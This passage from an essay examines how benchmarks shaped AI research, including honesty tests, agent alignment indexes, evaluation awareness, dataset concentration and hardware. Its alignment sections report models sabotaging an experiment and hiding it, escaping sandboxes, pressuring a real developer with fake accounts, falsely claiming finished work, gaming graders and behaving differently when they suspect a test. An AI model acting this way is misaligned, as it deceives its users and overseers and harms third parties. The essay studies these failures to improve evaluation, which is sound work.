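| 1931 | 1934 | No | No |

A test that graded only the answers given under pressure would pass the lie in the bottom row, because the answer happens to be true, and fail the sincere mistake above it.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK as having more than 1,500 examples in six categories. Some test whether a model will invent statistics, stand by a falsehood it stated earlier, or misreport a well-known fact when the situation makes that convenient. In others, the instructions give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story, so researchers don't need to ask what it believes. The remaining two categories ask a model to continue a draft that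 contains falsehoods or to write disinformation.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. They also found that leading models, including some that did well on truthfulness benchmarks, had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. On this evidence, MASK avoids the problem that *Safetywashing* identified, because developers could not expect to raise the honesty score just by building a bigger model.

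Two of the categories stretch the meaning of lying. A user who asks for disinformation knows that it is false, so a model that writes it may help deceive other people but does not deceive the user. An overall score that counts both this and misleading the user mixes obedience with dishonesty, which call for different remedies. It is also hard to determine what a model believes. An unsure model might answer 1934 once and 1931 later without trying to mislead, although repeating the neutral question would help identify such cases.

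The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced a narrower test of honesty in June 2026. RealityTest checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when someone asks, an answer that would lose Turing's imitation game. It covers speech and text in five languages, with questions based on how real users raise the subject.

### Agents at work

AI agents use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, so they can do things that a chatbot that only replies cannot, such as deleting a folder. They also report on their own work, and the people who delegated the task may not check the report.

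*ODCV-Bench* tests agents in 40 staged scenarios where they can meet a performance target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. An agent managing deliveries, for instance, might be able to improve its punctuality figures by editing the records. In one version of each scenario, the instructions explicitly tell the agent to optimize the figure, and in the other it is only under pressure to do so. Comparing the versions helps distinguish an agent that follows bad orders from one that breaks rules on its own initiative. The benchmark grades each violation from 0 to 5 for severity, and its main score is the percentage of scenarios graded 3 or higher.

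Staged tests can also reveal harmful behaviour before it occurs in real use. In a simulated AI laboratory, Anthropic found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had secretly ruined an experiment it objected to. The model replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros, let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when someone directly asked it to vouch for the work. Several other models also interfered without permission but disclosed it.

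Arena launched its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026. It compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people had used agents for their own work, rather than in invented situations. The Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) describes the three kinds of failure the index covers: taking actions the user did not ask for, attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have completed a task.

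The sessions come from Arena's Agent Mode, where users write code, research subjects and prepare documents. When it launched its agent rankings in June, Arena explained that it assigns the model for each session at random. Otherwise, a model that attracted people with difficult projects might look worse than it was. For an outcome $Y$, such as whether a session contains a false claim, the effect of using model $m$ is

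$$\tau_m = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m'=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid m']$$

where $M$ is the number of models. If three models made false claims in 4%, 6% and 8% of sessions, the average would be 6% and the first model's effect would be −2 points. In the June analysis, agents that received a request with several parts usually covered all of them. When they fell short, they typically left one part incomplete, and in rarer cases they presented the incomplete work as finished, which Arena called "bluffing".

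OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models on the first index. OpenAI had several models near the top, Opus 5.5 came sixth, and Claude Fable came ninth. Newer generations did better than older ones, but even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they had not run.

*Safetywashing* would lead one to expect improvement across generations from a disguised measure of capability. Arena's other rankings offer a rough check. On 22 November, Opus 5.5 ranked second on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), but GPT-6.1 Sol ranked thirteenth and Grok 4.7 was not in the top 15. Coding skill therefore doesn't seem to explain the alignment scores entirely, although three models are too few to estimate a correlation and several new models had arrived in the meantime.

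Real sessions have the advantage of being unstaged, but they contain few opportunities for the worst kinds of behaviour. If Arena had divided its 90,000 sessions evenly, each model would have had about 3,300. A model that fails seriously once in 10,000 sessions would then have about a 72% chance of showing no such failure. There are also some false claims that an outsider could not detect, such as when an agent misstates what it read in a document that the user has since removed.

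People could hardly read all the sessions, and using AI judges instead could introduce bias. Arena's research found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. That study concerned preferences, and a judge may be more reliable when it looks for a deleted file, but the same bias could affect its assessment of whether an agent exceeded its instructions. Arena also earns money from companies whose models it ranks, which makes independent checks of the scoring more important.

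A second Arena ranking, published on 3 December 2026, measures whether agents will carry out dangerous requests. Arena selected 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations, including requests for help with cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It tested 15 open-weight models on each request five times, in a sandbox with no connection to the internet or real accounts. Other models judged whether the agent had helped. The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), but the rate ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

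Counting requests instead of runs makes the models look worse. M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five runs, and the average for all the models was 28.8%. If each run had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, M3.1 Flash would have complied at least once with $1 - 0.558^5$, or about 95%, of the requests. The actual figure is lower because the model consistently refused some requests and frequently accepted others. The rate over five attempts is more relevant for someone with a harmful purpose who is willing to keep trying.

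Agents that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases, an agent refused only after it had taken some action. A benchmark that scored only the final message would have counted these as ordinary refusals.

### How much a low failure rate proves

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of three Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These results seem to show rapid progress, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

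Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or stated suspicion that it is being tested, has become very common. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test runs, suspects a test in 960 of them and misbehaves in 31. If suspicion makes no difference, the model will also misbehave about 3% of the time in ordinary use. But if suspicion prevents all misbehaviour, all 31 failures came from the 40 runs in which the model suspected nothing, and the rate in ordinary use could be as high as 78%. The test result is 3.1% in both cases, so it can't alone rule out a rate well above 3% in ordinary use. The example combines a failure rate from Anthropic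 with a rate of suspicion from AISI, and the two used different tests. A model that considers whether it is being tested also won't necessarily change its behaviour, and nothing suggests that the true rate for Mythos 5.2 is anywhere near 78%.

Models do not always say when they suspect they are being tested. Researchers have looked for unstated suspicions by translating a model's internal signals into text. In a scenario that tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would assist with blackmail, the translation read roughly "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", while the model's written reasoning expressed no doubt. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, an online essay, reports signs of unspoken suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use. The translation could be wrong in individual cases, but errors that were equally common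 in tests and normal use would not explain this difference.

Anthropic tries to measure whether awareness of being evaluated affects what its models do. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signals connect the model's awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect. The criticism is fair, because a model that suspects it is being evaluated might behave better, behave worse or merely mention its suspicion.

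An experiment can measure the effect of test awareness directly by changing what the model believes and keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes giving two Claude models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it is evidence that awareness can lower a failure rate considerably, and that a testing method adequate for one version of a model may fail for the next.

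Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

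*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think nothing is real.

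Newer models behaved better in the follow-up work, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Evaluation awareness weakens good results much more than bad ones, because a pass is good evidence only if the model would have done the same without suspecting a test, while a failure is informative either way.

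This asymmetry affects how to read other results. When AISI placed models partway through an act of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The first three figures show that the behaviour exists, but the zero is harder to interpret. AISI urged caution about the results because models' awareness of being tested was increasing and the tests covered few kinds of misbehaviour.

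Reading a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion may also become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Alignment tests and release decisions

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, giving favourable user ratings more weight than expert testers' doubts. In 2026, alignment tests became able to stop a model, after an OpenAI security test went wrong in July and agents broke into another company's systems. METR concluded in August that the agents did this mainly to learn how the test was scored. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and held back certain larger training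 runs for longer. OpenAI says it resumed one large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions another reason for caution, the potentially critical cybersecurity risks posed by the forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra and similar models have to pass before the company's own staff can use them. Testing agents before internal use makes sense because the July incident happened before any release.

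Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

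A delay after a failed test is stronger evidence of the test's influence than a company's promise to take results into account, because a delay costs money and gives competitors time. The prospect of a delay also gives developers a stronger reason to improve the score. After a failure, a developer has to change the model and test it again. If the developer used the failed test to decide what to change, a pass the second time is weaker evidence than a pass the first time would have been.

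In addition to using fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Models' ability to recognise staged scenarios is less of a problem when monitoring real work, provided that they do not change their behaviour when they suspect they are being monitored.

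### Training a model to pass

Training against an honesty benchmark could make a model more honest, but perhaps only in the kinds of situations the benchmark tests. Ren and colleagues improved honesty on MASK with simple methods, including representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal signals. BERT stopped relying on a misleading shortcut after training on HANS examples, but the new sentences it then got right were of the same type as the training examples. A model trained on MASK might similarly stay honest under the benchmark's six kinds of pressure but still lie under a different kind.

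Evaluation awareness adds a problem that BERT did not have. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 30% of the runs where it does not suspect a test, and never takes them when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of its training runs, it takes shortcuts in 30% of the remaining 4%, or 1.2% of all training runs. Training therefore has few chances to penalize the shortcuts. In ordinary use, where the model would rarely suspect a test, it would take them nearly 30% of the time.

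Results from Fable 5.2 partly fit this pattern. On a benchmark that peralice helps to develop, which offers models tempting shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. At first peralice thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem, and that the grader had marked the few remaining runs as cheating by mistake. On closer inspection, the grader was right. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences mattered.

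peralice then gave the model a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, an ordinary coding benchmark, that had exploitable flaws and a target too high to reach easily. Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. It did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the benchmark measured and tailored its solution to the test cases. On peralice's estimate, it lied, overclaimed and took advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. The improvement on the specially built benchmark had apparently not spread to these other forms of dishonesty.

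This doesn't establish that Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 on similar traps. The model could have become better at recognising them because it is more capable overall. Anthropic also asks Claude, in its published principles, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A proper experiment would train copies of one model with and without a set of alignment tests, then compare them on tasks that neither could recognise as tests.

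Training directly on the Alignment Index might produce other side effects. An agent could avoid false claims of completion by saying almost nothing about its work, and avoid unauthorised actions by asking permission for every step. Both habits would raise the score and make the agent tiresome to use. A buyer could notice the loss of usefulness because Arena publishes separate rankings for task outcomes and for how well agents respond to correction, but a laboratory that selected versions by the alignment score alone might miss it.

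Records of real misbehaviour provide a check that does not depend on staging a convincing test. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it did to conceal this. In 25 of them, the agent did both. The catalogue cannot provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. It also includes only cases that someone discovered, so it omits any that agents concealed successfully.

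## What the cases share and how much the benchmarks caused

In nearly every case so far, systems got better at whatever the benchmark scored. The cases differ in how much else improved and in how well the gains can be traced to the benchmark. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is that researchers changed direction because of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Judge | What earned a high score | What gained | What the score left out | What carried over | Evidence of steering |
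|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | People, after a short chat | Seeming human | Personas and deliberate slips | Accuracy, usefulness | Very little | Strong for contest entrants, weak for the field |
| Chess tournaments | Rules of the game | Winning | Full-width search, later self-play | How people think | Self-play worked for Go, full-width search did not | Moderate |
| DARPA speech tests | Reference transcript | Few wrong words | Statistical models | Meaning | Shared tests spread to translation and retrieval | Moderate, for speeding up a change already under way |
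| ImageNet | One label per photograph | Naming the object | Deep convolutional networks | Location, overall shape | Rankings on web images, less so on practical ones | Fairly strong for designs after AlexNet |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE | Answer key | Labelling short texts | Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Writing at length | Rankings on similar tasks | Moderate |
| Mathematics and code | Answer key, software tests or proof checker | A correct result | Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards | Clarity, ease of maintenance | Some open problems in mathematics | Strong where the checker also supplies the reward |
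| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | The preferred answer | Tuning for style, many private versions | Mistakes that visitors miss | Unclear | Strong for Meta's entry, weaker for released models |
| Alignment tests | Answer keys, AI judges | Good behaviour in the test | Unclear so far | Behaviour when a model suspects no test | Uncertain | Strong for delayed releases, weak for research methods |

The evidence that benchmarks influenced development is strongest for small decisions. CMU dropped alternative pronunciations because accuracy improved without them, and Meta entered a chattier model on the Arena than the one it released. Showing that a benchmark changed the direction of a whole field is much harder, because chips, data and money were usually changing at the same time.

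### How the judge affects the errors

People who judge by impression reward whatever they take as a sign of quality. Jones and Bergen's participants judged by writing style, and Arena's visitors favoured longer answers. Such signs are often informative, but developers can produce them without improving quality, and mistakes the judge can't detect don't lower the rating. More raters would not fix this, because if 70 out of 100 people prefer the reply with the wrong date for a bridge, about 7,000 out of 10,000 will too.

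A benchmark with an answer key gives no points for a fluent wrong answer. Its usual fault is that a system can reach the listed answer by an unintended route, such as recognizing the water around a boat or remembering a published bug fix. A key can also penalize good answers that its makers did not foresee, as BLEU does with correct but unexpected translations. Outsiders can check for these faults. Researchers tested models on MNLI with half of each question removed, and OpenAI's engineers reviewed SWE-bench's tests problem by problem. Arena votes are harder to check because they don't record why a visitor preferred one answer.

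When a system is scored by the result of a game, or by a program that checks a formal proof, there is hardly any gap between the score and what it is meant to measure. The distortion comes from what the result omits, such as how much computation the system used. Deep Blue's victory would have counted the same if it had examined a thousandth as many positions. Software tests resemble games because they involve running the program to see what happens, but they try only a few inputs, so they also share some of the weaknesses of an answer key.

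Each problem therefore needs its own remedy. Better-informed judges help when scores depend on impressions, and fresh questions and audits help when scores depend on answer keys. Contests decided by outcomes can also count the resources used, such as computing time, as McCarthy wanted for chess. Alignment tests need all of these remedies because they combine fixed questions, staged tasks and AI judges. They also have a problem that chess tournaments did not, because a model may gain by recognizing that it is being tested and changing its behavior.

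### The case that benchmarks narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson make the most ambitious claim about benchmarks' influence. They argue that benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and then helped it crowd out other approaches until most of the field was building ever-larger networks. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including some who had introduced the shared tests at DARPA and NIST. They also searched 90,000 papers, published from 1993 to 2018 in 14 leading venues, for terms linked to five approaches to AI.

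Koch and Peterson's explanation starts with what reviewers used to value. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced learning curves. Once large networks had the highest accuracy, the safest way to publish a record was to slightly alter the current best network. Making the network or the dataset bigger usually helped too. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the gains from scaling might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

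A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes the relationship between benchmarks and large neural networks as a "symbiosis". Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which the networks excelled. The networks were also hard to interpret, so reviewers and theorists had more trouble assessing them in other ways, and the field relied even more on benchmarks. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, suggests that benchmarks also help sustain the pace of research. They let researchers set theoretical disputes aside and work on steady improvements, which continue as researchers replace each saturated benchmark with a harder one.

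Koch and Peterson counted papers and found that research on neural networks grew explosively from 2013, while the number of papers on the other approaches stayed roughly level and so became a shrinking share of a fast-growing field. This fits their account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that researchers moved to a method that worked better. Paper counts can't show whether an abandoned approach would have produced better results with more work.

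The timing also counts against benchmarks as the main cause. Shared tests had been spreading since the late 1980s, yet for about 25 years researchers continued to use a variety of methods. Decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models were each popular for a time. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to reviewers who cared about more than accuracy and to limited data and computing power, which kept the rival methods close in performance. Their evidence implies that benchmarking narrowed the range of methods only after one method could use far more data and computing power than the others.

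Campolo quotes the statistician David Donoho's stronger claim that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields that applied the common task method systematically. This pattern suggests that the method contributed to the success, but problems with plentiful data and clear answers are easier both to benchmark and to solve. Koch and Peterson describe two contests that help separate these explanations. In 2017 social scientists ran the Fragile Families competition, in which teams predicted families' life outcomes from survey data, and machine learning could not make up for the thin data. Structural biologists held a contest every two years to predict the shapes of proteins, and Google DeepMind effectively solved that task on its second entry. Both fields had a common task and a metric, so having them was not enough for success. The protein contest's accuracy metric also did not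 measure understanding of how a protein folds, which DeepMind's program does not explain.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

If benchmarks narrow research, one would expect researchers to crowd onto a small number of them. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this with records from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued papers and the datasets they used. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

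$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of datasets, $x_i$ is how often papers used dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, and papers use one 70 times and the others 10 times each. The double sum is 360 and $2n^2\bar{x}$ is 800, so the ratio is 0.45, which the correction for small samples raises to 0.60.

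That was also the median for the 133 tasks in 2020. The researchers estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after allowing for the size and age of each task. The rise was slower in language research and depended somewhat on the statistical model. Across the whole site, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Researchers also often used datasets created for other tasks. In the typical computer vision task, these made up about 72% of papers' dataset choices, compared with 27% in language research. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images tested their systems on datasets made for that purpose. Koch gave a social reason for this in the AIhub interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), saying that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but still need a widely recognized one for the paper to seem legitimate.

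Convenience has shaped benchmark choices from the start. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Bell Labs researchers collected letters and digits handwritten by 50 people, and how one of them, Highleyman, offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. He called the collection an "unintended, incomplete" standard and thought a proper one should be better designed. It was still useful, because it showed that a method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters got only 19.6% of Highleyman's right.

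The study of concentration doesn't show that popular datasets changed what anyone worked on. Researchers who already wanted to work on face recognition would naturally use the best-known face datasets. Koch and colleagues state that showing how the twelve institutions shape the research agenda was beyond the paper's scope, and Koch told AIhub that the paper assessed the risks of relying on a few datasets but did not test whether the harm was occurring.

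Benchmark use looks different for current language models. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found that 11 developers highlighted 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases in 2025. A few of these could still dominate, since the total doesn't show how often each one appeared. The larger change is that a company can now choose which benchmarks to announce after seeing its scores, whereas ImageNet entrants knew the test in advance. A benchmark that a company first considers when writing the announcement can't have influenced how it trained the model.

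### Chips, data and money

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) offers a rival explanation for the success of neural networks. An idea wins this lottery when it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, including a way to train convolutional networks. But conventional processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications deep networks require. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, could do many of these calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, other researchers solved the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

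Hardware explains the timing of AlexNet better than the benchmark does. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to a 1989 network's, but with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Nobody could have trained a network that large in 1995, so no contest could have rewarded one. Hardware is less useful for explaining why researchers trained networks to assign a single label to a photograph, since the same chips could have trained networks for many other purposes. The benchmark probably had more influence over which problem researchers chose, and the hardware over which method solved it.

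The two influences can also reinforce each other. In chess, the benchmark helped determine the hardware. Hooker notes that chess was one of the few narrow tasks for which companies would sponsor specialised machines, because beating a human champion brought prestige. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can steer chip design by creating a market for it. Manufacturers now design chips for the networks that people already use, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could entrench transformers, the design behind most language models, at the expense of text diffusion, which lacks efficient hardware. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so an advantage that a method first gained on a benchmark could outlast the benchmark.

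The effect of data is even harder to separate from the effect of the contests. ImageNet was both a competition and a source of labelled training images. If its makers had released the images without a contest, AlexNet's designers could still have trained on them, though fewer people might have noticed the result. DARPA's recordings were also used for both training and competition. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and the same is true of different data.

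Companies had reasons besides benchmarks to favour large networks. Google and Facebook already owned vast collections of data and the computers to process them, and scaling gave them predictable improvements. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. That money would have influenced the field however it evaluated models.

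Benchmark scores show some signs of product strategy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicted how well each model should do on a benchmark from its general capability. Claude models tended to beat the prediction on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The paper calls this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimized for different things. Both companies could see the same leaderboards, so if the difference is real, their own priorities must have determined which ones they took seriously.

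### Published and unpublished scores

In the same paper, released in December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tested for gaming by comparing models' estimated capability on nine benchmarks for which a leading laboratory had published a score and ten for which none had. All of the benchmarks dated from 2024 or later, which kept the two groups similar in difficulty. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group.

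The unit comes from a formula for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, another 0.12 units would raise that to 53%. On this scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so 0.12 is about a ninth of the distance between them. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, which makes the difference worth about two and a half months of progress. (The paper puts it at a sixth of a year, slightly less than its own rate implies.)

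Random divisions of the benchmarks produced a difference at least this large about 22% of the time on average, so chance could easily explain it.

Publication is an imperfect sign of optimization. The paper counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight laboratories had reported a score on it, so a benchmark reported only by Mistral would still count as optimized-for when the researchers assessed a Claude model. Such misclassification makes the groups more alike and could hide a real effect. A laboratory might also practise on a benchmark and then not publish a disappointing result. Training for benchmarks in one group can also improve scores in the other. The paper's full list puts SWE-bench Verified among the publicized benchmarks and GSO-Bench, which tests whether agents can make software faster, among the others, but practice at programming should help with both.

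The result is therefore good evidence that scores on publicized benchmarks aren't grossly inflated relative to scores on less publicized ones, at least for models up to late 2025, though it can't rule out inflation for particular models. Epoch AI acknowledges that its capability index may overestimate models whose developers optimize for certain benchmarks. It runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective reporting.

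### Whether rankings carry over

Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks rank models reliably even when the scores themselves mean little outside the benchmark. If he is right, a field could choose the right methods with a flawed test, and many of these worries would be less serious. ImageNet's rankings hold for other photographs from the web, but much less for practical tasks such as diagnosing leaf disease.

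The defence also depends on models being comparably prepared for the test, as Hardt recognizes. Language models differ in how much they have practised a test's format, which can change their ranking.

Different benchmarks rank language models fairly similarly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.68 for pairs of benchmarks from different categories. Benchmarks can correlate this strongly and still disagree about which model is best. For example, if one benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them C, A, B, D, E, the correlation is 0.7, and both place the same two models last. Much of the correlation may come from including models of different ages, because a recent model beats one from two years earlier at almost everything.

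The way evaluators run a test adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that any two scores are hard to compare because choices at every stage can change the result. These include the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and the computing power it may use. Rankings are probably most trustworthy inside a single laboratory, where developers can compare two versions of a model with similar preparation and an identical set-up, as translation researchers did with BLEU. Public leaderboards lack both of these controls, and the gaps between the top companies are often smaller than the differences that testing choices could produce.

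### Examples, task, metric and judge

The designer of a benchmark chooses the examples, the task, the metric and the judge. Of the four, the test examples seem to have the least influence on which method wins. *ImageNot* replaced every ImageNet photograph and category, and the model designs still ranked in the same order. Examples matter much more when a model also trains on them. Repainting ImageNet's training pictures made one network rely mainly on shape, and training on extra sentence pairs stopped BERT from relying on matching words.

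Changing the task can change which methods work best. Full-width search was the best way to play chess but nearly useless for Go, although success in both was measured by wins. Fine-tuned systems dominated SuperGLUE, but they became less appealing once people wanted a single model that could follow new requests without further training.

The metric and the judge matter most when their scores are used as training rewards. Training for immediate user satisfaction made Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant far more likely to claim features that a product lacked. DeepSeek's model improved most at whatever its rewards covered at the time. When scores aren't used directly in training, a metric's effect depends more on circumstances. In chess tournaments, for example, the metric was still wins, but faster computers changed which method won.

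The evidence therefore suggests that the choice of task had the most influence on which capabilities were optimized, followed closely by the metric and the judge, except that these mattered more than the task when they supplied the training signal. This order is tentative because the experiments measured different things, such as a drop in a network's ranking and a rise in false claims, which have no common scale. A better experiment would start with several copies of one model, change a single choice in the training of each, and compare the copies on work that none of the benchmarks had covered.
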